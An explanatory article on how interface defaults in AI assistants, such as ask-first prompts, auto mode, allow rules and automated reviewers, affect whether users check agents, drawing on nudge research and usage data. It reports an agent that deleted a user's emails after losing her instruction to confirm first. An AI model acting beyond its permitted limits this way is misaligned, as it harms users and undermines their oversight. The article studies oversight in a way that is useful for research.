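# How interface defaults in AI assistants affect whether users check and override them

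## What is a default in an AI assistant, and what counts as oversight?

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer requests and, increasingly, to carry out tasks such as sending email, editing files or placing orders. A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. Some defaults affect how much of the assistant's work a person gets to see. For example, one may determine whether the assistant asks permission before it deletes a file, and another whether it sends a reply immediately or saves it as a draft. Oversight means a person examining what an assistant does or proposes, with the ability to change or stop it. A person overrides the assistant when they reject, edit or reverse something it did or proposed.

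### One inbox, three defaults

Suppose someone with 400 unread messages asks an assistant to clear their inbox. It can read, archive, delete and reply to messages. In the cases below, the request and the model stay the same, and only the default changes.

If the default is to act immediately, the user sees a progress line and then a summary: 310 messages archived, 60 deleted, 30 replies sent. By then, the user can no longer stop the replies. If one of the deleted messages is an unpaid invoice, the user finds out by looking through the trash folder, or later from whoever sent the invoice.

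If the default is to ask first, the assistant stops before deleting the first email and shows two buttons, approve and reject. More requests follow, perhaps one for each reply. A user who walks away will come back to a full inbox, because the assistant does nothing without a click.

Under the third default, the assistant drafts replies but doesn't send them. The user finds 30 drafts and can rewrite any of them. When the user presses send, every sentence they didn't change goes out as the assistant wrote it.

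Products on the market offer all three. When Anthropic's assistant Claude is connected to a Gmail account, it asks for approval by default before it sends, replies to or forwards a message, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. The exception is a setting called Auto mode, in which these actions can go ahead unless an automated check flags them or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Google's experimental Gemini Agent shows a plan first, and the user taps Confirm or Decline for each task in it. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* also describes a "Confirm all" button, which replaces several checks with one tap. In Gmail, the user clicks to get a draft reply from Gemini to an open email, according to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*.

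### Kinds of default

Setting defaults, such as "ask first" and "act at once", determine when the assistant must stop for a person. Pre-filled content, such as a draft reply or a recommended option, stands unless the user changes it. The distinction matters because users judge an action under a setting default, usually with a yes or no, whereas with pre-filled content they judge a text or a choice and can be partly right.

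An ask-first setting produces permission prompts, each a request to approve or reject one action before the assistant takes it. A user can therefore do nothing in two ways, by never opening the settings menu, which leaves the prompts on, or by ignoring a prompt, which blocks the action. Ask-first settings protect people well when they are away from the screen, but it is much less clear whether they protect someone who is at the screen and wants the job finished.

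Opt-in review is a check that happens only if the user asks for it or switches it on. Reading through the trash folder after an act-at-once run is opt-in review, and so is setting a Gmail tool to "Always ask" while Claude is in Auto mode. A check can move from one category to the other when a company changes its default. An October 22 update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans the following week. People on those plans now have to turn on the prompt to approve each email. By default, the prompt is replaced by an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks the assistant's actions.

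A single product can also act immediately on some things by default and ask first on others. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that in Gmail, Claude's read-only tools start at "Always allow" and its writing and deleting tools at "Needs approval". Several people may also be able to set the default. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes its mode for a new terminal session from an explicit instruction in the command that starts it. Without one, it uses a settings file, and if that doesn't specify a mode, the built-in default. An administrator can write that settings file for a whole company. If the file turns on prompts, they are the default for a developer there who never chose them, whatever built-in default Anthropic ships.

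The vocabulary of the products can mislead here. In the configuration files that Anthropic documents, the mode that stops before most file edits and commands still has the value "default", although ordinary interactive sessions now start in auto mode. "Default" below always refers to what happens when the user does nothing, never to the name of a setting. (A dark pattern, a term that often comes up in arguments about defaults, is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Plenty of defaults are nothing of the kind.)

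A typed request is not a setting either, because the model can lose it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete emails from her inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The instruction had worked on a small test mailbox, but Yue said the agent lost it on the real one during context compaction, when software shortens a long conversation to fit within what the model can read at once (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*). A permission setting that the surrounding program enforces does not depend on what remains in the model's context.

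### What role is left to the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define an agent as a software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment, and its autonomy as the extent to which developers design it to run without the user's involvement. How often an agent stops for a person therefore doesn't depend only on how capable it is. To illustrate, they imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay fixed. It receives the same request five times, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and only the user's role changes.

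| Level | User's role | How the work goes | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarizes on request | Full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and consults the user on direction | Comment, pause, request changes |
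| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and returns only for obstacles, passwords and actions that need sign-off | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch |

The inbox examples fit this scheme loosely. A user who edits drafts is roughly a collaborator, one who answers prompts is an approver, and one who reads a summary afterwards is close to an observer. This last user usually has more control than an off-switch provides, because most assistants will accept a follow-up request to undo what they did.

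The central claim holds up well against current software. In Claude Code, one keystroke moves a running session from auto mode to Manual mode, and the same model keeps doing the work. Capability still matters, because Anthropic does not support auto mode on older models such as Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of model limits which settings a user can have. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator would first run the agent with no help, then add user involvement step by step until the agent passes a success threshold, and assign an autonomy level based on how much help it needed. A weak agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and could be rated at a low autonomy level, even though nobody designed it to involve the user.

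Levels are useful for understanding defaults because somebody picks which one applies. A product may offer three or four of these roles in a menu, and the default assigns one to everybody who never opens it.

The levels don't measure how well anyone performs the role. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and they point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as dangerous as one that needs none. In practice, a level 4 product with an inattentive user works like a level 5 product, except that the user still has to click to approve.

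### Four measures of oversight

For oversight to save the invoice among the 60 messages, four things have to happen, and a study can measure each of them.

1. The assistant offers a check before (or soon after) the deletion.
2. The person looks at what it shows.
3. They catch the error, which here means recognizing the invoice as something they need.
4. They act on it, by rejecting the deletion or getting the message back.

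Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. A box that reads "Delete 60 messages?" without listing them doesn't let the user check which messages will be deleted. A user can also read the whole list and not recognize the sender. Yue more or less managed the first three steps but had trouble with the fourth. She saw what was happening to her inbox but couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

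Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe similar steps for overseeing high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. The overseer must have access to the right information, notice the relevant cues in it, and interpret them correctly. The overseer must then have the capability to intervene (authority, skill and willingness), and an intervention must be feasible in the situation. These steps follow the same order as the four measures, but the match is rough because noticing a cue falls somewhere between looking and catching.

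Gaube and colleagues' definition is stricter than the one used here because it requires oversight to be deliberate, with an organization assigning particular people to it and training them. A person clearing their inbox becomes an overseer when a dialog box appears, without having been assigned or trained. The framework does allow one person to be both user and overseer, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects it. But a radiologist has years of training in recognizing wrong answers. Results from trained professionals may not carry over to ordinary users of assistants, and when they don't, they probably overestimate how well those users oversee the assistant.

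### Why approval rate does not measure oversight

The approval rate, the share of permission prompts that users approve, is the easiest number for companies to collect because the software can log every click. Anthropic reports a rate of 97% for Claude Code. A figure like that can't establish on its own that nobody is checking, though that may well be true.

Two reviewers can have the same approval rate even if only one of them reads the prompts. If both are given the same 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous, the first might read them all and reject 30, including all 10 dangerous ones. The second might read none and reject 30 at random. Those random rejections will include 0.3 dangerous prompts on average (30 × 10/1,000), and about three times in four they will include none. Both reviewers approve 970 prompts, or 97%.

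The two reviewers differ in their detection rate, the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer catches. The first catches 100% and the second catches 3% on average. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, which would usually also involve measuring false alarms, the harmless prompts that a reviewer rejects. The first reviewer rejects 20 of the 990 harmless prompts, about 2%. The second rejects harmless and dangerous prompts at the same rate, about 3%, which means that this reviewer can't tell them apart.

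A lower approval rate does not necessarily mean better oversight. An ideal reviewer who rejected only the 10 dangerous prompts would approve 99%, more than the person clicking at random.

The approval rate limits how many dangerous actions a reviewer could have caught. If 50 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous and the reviewer rejected only 30 prompts, at least 20 dangerous actions got through. But using this limit requires knowing how many prompts were dangerous, which click logs don't show. Someone has to plant dangerous prompts in an experiment or grade real ones afterward, and either takes much more work than counting clicks.

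### Habituation and automation bias

People may get nothing from a check in front of them because of habituation, a decline in response to something a person meets repeatedly. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes from Rankin and colleagues, excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues regard habituation as a serious threat to computer security warnings, which permission prompts closely resemble.

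Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they wrongly follow its recommendation. The bias is much older than language models. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is hard to combat because its technical, psychological and social causes interact.

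Of the four measures, habituation mostly reduces looking, and automation bias mostly reduces catching. A habituated user clicks through the fortieth prompt without reading it. A user with automation bias may read all of a draft reply, notice a date that looks odd, and assume the assistant got it from somewhere. Showing fewer prompts should help the first user, but there is no obvious reason it would help the second.

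## How strongly do defaults shape choices in general?

Most research on defaults is about pensions, organ donation, insurance and shopping. It shows fairly well how often people keep a preselected option, but it is much less informative about how carefully they examine that option, which is what matters for oversight.

### The average effect and the spread around it

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from 55 studies with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-out version of a choice, where people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version, where they got it only if they asked for it. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by a Cohen's d of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages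 divided by the typical spread within the groups. Allowing for results that came from the same study or article lowers the figure slightly, to 0.63.

Results differ a great deal between studies. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, two showed one in the opposite direction, and ten showed no significant effect. Sampling chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so most of it reflects real differences between the studies. Reversals can be large. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) describe a study of parents deciding whether their sons should get the HPV vaccine. When vaccination was the default, 52% accepted it, compared with 75% when it wasn't.

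Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, members of the same team suggest that defaults have more influence when people care less about the outcome. They give the example of search engines. Few people care much which one they use, and Google has paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default in their browsers. People probably care just as little about an assistant's permission settings, at least until something goes wrong.

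### Converting the effect into percentages

What d = 0.68 means for a yes-or-no choice depends on how many people would choose the option anyway. The usual conversion works with odds, the number of people who say yes for each person who says no. It multiplies d by π/√3, about 1.81, to get the natural logarithm of the odds ratio:

ln(odds ratio) = 0.68 × 1.81 ≈ 1.23, so the odds ratio ≈ 3.4

Making an option the default multiplies the odds that people end up with it by about 3.4. If half of people would opt in, the odds go from 1:1 to 3.4:1, and uptake rises to 77%. If only 3% would opt in, the odds go from 3:97 to about 10:97, and uptake rises to just under 10%.

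Jachimowicz and colleagues used a different formula, the arcsine transformation, for their yes-or-no results. In this formula, d is the difference between the two groups' values of 2 × arcsin(√p), where p is the share of a group that chose the option. The values in the last column below come from reversing this formula.

| Uptake when people must opt in | Uptake as the default, log-odds formula | Uptake as the default, arcsine formula |
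|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 81% |
| 20% | 46% | 52% |
| 3% | 10% | 24% |

The formulas roughly agree when the starting rate is near 50%, and a rise from 50% to 77% also matches the average shift of 27 percentage points in the 38 yes-or-no results. At a starting rate of 3%, their estimates are far apart, and d alone isn't enough to determine which is closer to the truth. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), whose data include 123 randomized trials with over 20 million people, gives some reason to prefer the lower estimate. It found that interventions tended to have less effect on people with low motivation than on people with moderately high motivation.

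But low uptake does not always mean low motivation. If 3% of users switch on an opt-in review, the other 97% may not want it, and many will switch it off if a company makes it the default. Or they may never have opened the menu, in which case a new default could change far more than either formula predicts. Organ donor registers seem to be an example of the second case. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 2003 comparison by Johnson and Goldstein in which the percentage of people signed up was in the high nineties in opt-out countries and in the tens in opt-in countries. Preferences are unlikely to differ that much between countries. Most people in both groups probably never got around to deciding.

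### Why people stay with a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues test three explanations, from earlier work by Dinner and others, for why defaults affect choices. One is effort, since keeping the default is easier than switching. Another is implied endorsement, where people treat the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The third, which they call endowment, is that the default becomes a reference point. People feel they already have the preselected option, so switching feels like giving something up.

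All three reasons could apply to someone who leaves Claude in auto mode. That person may not want to look for the setting, may assume that Anthropic chose a safe default, or may see permission prompts as a loss of speed they already have.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each proposed mechanism (endorsement, endowment and effort). Default effects were larger in studies with higher endorsement or endowment ratings, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations per point on either scale. Effort ratings did not predict the size of the effect.

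Effort may still matter, because the coders were working from descriptions of other people's experiments, few of which deliberately varied how hard it was to switch. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by checking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement. For this reason, Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about their failure to find an effect of effort. The endowment result is also somewhat uncertain, because it fell short of significance under a more conservative test. Even with the mechanisms and all the study characteristics in the model, more than 90% of the variation still reflected unexplained differences between studies.

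The endorsement result is probably the most useful of these for AI assistants. A user who knows little about prompt injection or file permissions has good reason to treat the company's default as advice. A company can therefore change what users believe is safe by changing a default, even unintentionally.

### Does the effect survive publication bias?

Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, which inflates any average computed from published work. The main dispute about this bias concerns nudges, a broader category that includes defaults. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Other examples include reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbors.

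In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled 455 results from 214 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. For defaults alone they found 0.62, close to the estimate by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire. Small studies in their data tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. Assuming severe bias lowered the average for all nudges to 0.03, but they thought the data only partly supported that assumption.

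*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the corrected data by averaging over many models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data well. The average effect for all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The paper gives no separate figure for defaults, which belong to a category called "structure" along with changes such as altering the range of options. The average for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12 (95% interval 0 to 0.43), and the evidence was about evenly balanced between some effect and none. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the category's average was 0.23 and the evidence favored an effect by about three to one.

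Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges in general but made an exception for defaults, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues. The citation supports that exception only if research on defaults is less biased than research on nudges in general, and there is some evidence that it is. One of the three corrections, trim and fill, estimates which studies are missing by checking whether results scatter evenly around the average. It cut the average for all nudges to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues had applied it to defaults, it suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing and raised the average to 0.80. However, such checks are unreliable when true effects vary as much as these do.

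To avoid selective publication, DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial from two American "nudge units", teams that test such interventions for government agencies. The average nudge raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in trials from academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in 126 government trials covering 23 million people. The government trials were also much larger, with a median of about 10,000 people per treatment group, compared with 484 in the journal trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap between these average effects, and small samples make the problem worse.

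The 1.4-point figure does not measure the real-world effect of defaults, though people sometimes cite it that way, because DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of the comparison. The government data included only one such trial, since institutional constraints largely prevented the nudge units from changing defaults. DellaVigna and Linos expected defaults to have larger effects than the letters and emails that made up most of their sample.

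| Source | All nudges | Defaults alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Not studied | d = 0.68 |
| Mertens and colleagues | d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43 | d = 0.62 |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected for bias | d = 0.04 | No estimate; 0.12 for the category that includes defaults |
| Szaszi and colleagues, corrected for bias | d = −0.01 to 0.08 | No estimate; named as an exception |
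| DellaVigna and Linos | 8.7 points in journals, 1.4 in government trials | Excluded |

Several replies object to the averages themselves. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) looked up some of the studies behind the 0.43 average. The largest food result, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served 50% larger portions of pasta on some days and found that customers ate more of it. The study's author told them that it involved no nudge. They also pointed out that Maier and colleagues' estimate for financial nudges, exactly zero with no variation, implies that defaulting drivers into a type of car insurance has no effect on which type they get. On defaults, they suggested that publication bias might even run in reverse, since researchers may not bother to run or publish studies of an effect everyone already expects.

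Maier and colleagues had already allowed that some nudges might work, and in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* they agreed that variation between studies was an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) builds on this point. About 91% of the observed effects in the data are positive, so a model with an average near zero has to assume many unpublished negative results. This is because the models treat true effects as following a symmetric bell curve. If most nudges instead do almost nothing and a few do a lot, the same data could arise with few unpublished failures. The article estimates that the positive effects average 0.26 under one of the models and 0.44 under the other. These averages are evidence against the claim that all nudges are worthless, but they don't predict what a new nudge will achieve, because by definition they exclude the failures.

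Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarizes a review of 14 meta-analyses of nudges, which cover more than 1,600 studies. The pooled effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction, and the reviewers found no robust way to identify the settings where nudges succeed. They also rated most of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality.

On balance, defaults change choices, probably more than most other nudges do. The true average effect may well be smaller than 0.68, but none of the reanalyses estimates how much smaller, because none corrects the default studies separately.

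### Retirement saving over the long run

Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k), and some enroll new employees automatically unless they opt out. In the best-known study, by Madrian and Shea in 2001, 86% of new employees joined when enrollment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. That is an odds ratio of about 6, well above the average of 3.4.

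The gap in participation between workers who are enrolled automatically and those who have to sign up narrows over time because the second group keeps signing up. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among workers whose employer had not yet introduced automatic enrollment. About 25% took part after one month, 55% after two, and 80% by month 20. Many of those who joined later seem to have intended to join all along.

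*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) measured how much employees saved at nine firms that added automatic features to their savings plans between 2005 and 2011. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrollment alone raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income. Adding automatic escalation, which increases an employee's contribution rate over time unless they decline, raised it by another 0.2% of income. Averaged across the firms, the effect on saving was 77% smaller than the same data would suggest under the assumptions of early research.

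Part of the shortfall comes from the catching up described above. Employees also left their jobs before they had earned the full employer contribution, and 42% of the money in the accounts was cashed out when people left. The rest comes from employees opting out of escalation, which was common. Earlier work had put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly recorded whether people had opted out before the first increase and did not observe the increase itself. In 21 plans with automatic escalation, Choi and colleagues found that 43% of employees accepted the default on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

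Those figures may be unusually low. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, acceptance was 63% after one year and 60% after three. Choi and colleagues suggest that the employees they studied may have been more aware of each date as it came up. If so, the default lost influence when people noticed it, which is consistent with it working partly through inattention. Even higher acceptance would not support the early estimates. When Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's rates and made generous assumptions about the extra savers, escalation and enrollment together added only 1.1% of income.

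This is consistent with Madrian and Shea, whose result was about joining a retirement plan. Joining was easier to change than saving, because later decisions could undo much of the gain in saving. Across its trials, *Scaling Nudges* similarly reports smaller effects when researchers measure behavior broadly enough to capture what people do instead.

### Decisions made in seconds

People choose pensions slowly but often answer a permission prompt in seconds. White and colleagues tested whether that difference matters. They gave online participants a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity, with either donating or keeping the money as the default.

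In the first experiment, with 122 people, the default made almost no difference overall (50% donated when donating was the default, 48% when it wasn't). But it raised donations among people who decided in under 1.6 seconds and appeared to lower them among those who took longer than 3.9 seconds. People who decide quickly may differ from people who don't, so the next experiment controlled the time. It asked 119 people to imagine the same choice and gave them either two seconds or as long as they liked to decide.

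| Time allowed | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 73% | 31% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 57% |

In a third experiment with 222 people, the figures were 86% against 32% under the two-second limit. With unlimited time they were 74% against 57%, and the difference was not quite significant. A fourth experiment, with 637 people from a nationally representative American sample, confirmed that short decision times strengthen the default's effect, even for people who didn't know their time was limited.

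The groups in the second experiment had only about 30 people each, and the stakes were only ten cents. White and colleagues also note that two seconds may be too short for some people to switch options even if they want to. The effect shrank with only a little more time, since people with unlimited time in the second experiment used less than six seconds on average. Two earlier studies found that decision time made no difference, but their participants took between 20 seconds and five minutes. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation for default effects, because Madrian and Shea's employees had plenty of time and the default still affected their choices.

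### Why enrollment is a poor guide to checking

The evidence applies best to the settings menu. An ask-first setting that is on by default is an opt-out default, much like automatic enrollment, and most people will probably keep it for a while out of inertia. Researchers can test this directly with usage data from AI products.

A permission prompt forces a choice, and Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded comparisons with forced choice from their analysis. White and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Goldstein that included it. In that experiment, 82% of participants agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose. People who must answer can follow their own preferences, and someone who has asked an assistant to clear an inbox would usually prefer to have it cleared.

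Inertia also has the opposite effect on the two tasks. An employee who joins a pension plan and never thinks about it again goes on saving every month, because the payroll system does the work. A user who keeps the prompts on and never thinks about them again isn't checking anything. Each check takes fresh attention, and a developer who gets 40 prompts a day will face about 10,000 in a working year. (Cookie banners, which people meet daily, are a closer comparison than pensions.)

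Automatic escalation is the closest example of a repeated choice in the pension research. Acceptance fell from 43% to 29% over three dates, even though accepting took no effort. Careful reading does take effort, so it would probably decline at least as much over thousands of prompts.

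## Do users keep the oversight settings they are given?

An ask-first setting requires users to answer every prompt, so they are likely to change it sooner than they would leave a default pension plan. Usage data from programming assistants show that many users do change it. It is harder to tell how many of the rest keep the setting because it is the default.

### How Claude Code users moved away from prompts

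Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how often Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025 ran sessions on full auto-approve, where Claude acts without manual approval. When the study was published, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

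Newcomers already ran one in five of their sessions without prompts, so some of the departure from the default happens almost immediately. Even very experienced users ran fewer than half of their sessions this way.

Users can also interrupt Claude while it works. Anthropic measured the share of turns that users interrupted. A turn lasts until Claude finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic sees the two trends as a change in how users oversee Claude. In its view, new users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

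That is plausible, but the interruptions only partly support it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. But the study doesn't count the harmful actions that nobody interrupted, so it can't show what share of harmful actions users catch.

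The move away from prompts is also unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupted at a constant rate in each mode, and only the share of auto-approved sessions changed, from 20% to 40%. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the rest:

0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

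0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more in at least one of the modes. This may be because they take on harder tasks that need more human input, a possibility Anthropic also raises.

By contrast, Anthropic's own staff intervened less over time. Between August and December, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the other figures, which compare users by experience rather than following a group over calendar time. But a count of interventions is hard to interpret, because staff may have become less watchful or there may have been less to correct.

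### Leaving one rule at a time

A user can also leave the default gradually. When Claude Code asks for permission in Manual mode, the user can approve the action once or allow it from then on, according to Anthropic's *How we approach security*. The second choice creates an allow rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. After several similar actions, Claude Code offers to add such a rule, according to the security company UpGuard (2026). The rule has to cover variations of the command, so it can extend to any Python script or any web address. Accepting takes one click, and the rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it.

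Many users had taken this route by June 2026. Anthropic reported in August that 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Only 5% allowed every shell command, but another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. If these are shares of active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, almost everyone who had a rule had a very broad one.

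Anthropic also reports that by June, 62% of users had bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The 62% includes anyone who had ever done either, so a person who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts the same as one who never sees a prompt. The 25% is a better guide to how much work began without any prompts, but it understates how far users had moved away from them. It leaves out sessions where broad rules had much the same effect, as well as people who had switched to auto mode, which was then opt-in.

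Data from outside Anthropic show a similar pattern. In January, UpGuard analyzed 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public code projects on GitHub. About 14.5% of the files allowed any Python script, 14.4% allowed any Node script, and 22.2% allowed the command that deletes files. Only 1.1% contained a deny rule, which forbids an action outright. The sample may not be typical, since most developers keep these files private, and each file covers one project rather than one person, but the imbalance between allowing and denying is too large to dismiss. The rules Claude Code proposes to users are allow rules, which probably explains part of the imbalance.

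### Kiro, Codex and the choice of alternatives

Amazon's programming assistant Kiro has a setting called "trust-all-tools" that turns off approval requests. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report that 13.4% of interactive command-line sessions in a one-week sample started with the setting on. In the same week, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. Giri and Raina report that many users turned the setting on after repeated prompts interrupted their work. One customer complained of being "really tired of approving every single request."

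| What the company counted | Product and time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve, users with under 50 sessions | Claude Code, late 2025 to early 2026 | About 20% |
| Sessions on full auto-approve, users with 750 sessions | Claude Code, late 2025 to early 2026 | Over 40% |
| Sessions that started with prompts bypassed | Claude Code, June 2026 | 25% |
| Sessions that started with all tools trusted | Kiro, one week in 2026 | 13.4% |
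| Users with an allow rule for shell commands | Claude Code, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" | Claude Code, June 2026 | 62% |

Kiro's 13.4% is about half of Claude Code's 25%, but the defaults alone may not explain the gap. The products have different customers and may ask for approval at different rates. The Kiro figure also leaves out users who approve tools in advance by setting up a custom agent.

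Users' choice of oversight setting also depends on the alternatives available. Before April 2026, OpenAI's Codex offered a default mode that frequently asked for approval and a Full Access mode that removed those prompts (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). With only these two modes, a user willing to answer five prompts a day but not 40 had to accept all of them or none. A high share of users on full access may partly reflect the lack of a middle option. OpenAI and Amazon have since added automated reviewers to fill that gap, though Amazon's is off by default.

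### What practitioners say about their decisions

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines why people gave up permission prompts, which settings data can't explain. Between June and August, the researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used Claude Code. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could often choose several answers.

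Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and, the interviewee said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. However, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

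Respondents also described how they keep an eye on an agent once it is running:

| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits before the agent starts | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

The first row fits Anthropic's account of users who watch and step in, while the fourth looks more like neglect. But the two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 9% of respondents chose both. The same person may supervise one task closely and ignore another, and 70.1% said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. One interviewee was comfortable leaving an agent alone to write unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) inside a single folder. Another, with three hours to deliver something,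 would only test whether the code worked, without reading any of it.

Turning off prompts can also be a reasonable decision. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, where it can do less damage. Anthropic's June figures don't separate sessions in such environments from sessions with access to a developer's whole computer.

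Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue or a deadline. This is a good objection to offering an allow rule after a run of similar approvals. Users see the offer just when they are likely to be tired of prompts, and one click then approves similar actions for months. People may choose differently in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants could write standing rules for an agent before it started, and they chose "ask" for most of the rules.

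The survey probably overstates how careful users are. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. And 73% said they fully understood what their agents were doing, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

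### The self-selection problem

Users choose both their settings and how long they keep using the product, and either choice can produce a rising curve. The rise from 20% to over 40% therefore may not show how quickly a typical user abandons an ask-first default.

Suppose 100 people start using an assistant. Fifty are enthusiasts who auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the first day, and the other fifty never auto-approve any. The average among new users is 20%. If the cautious fifty all quit before their 750th session, the average among users who reach that session is 40%, even though nobody has changed a setting.

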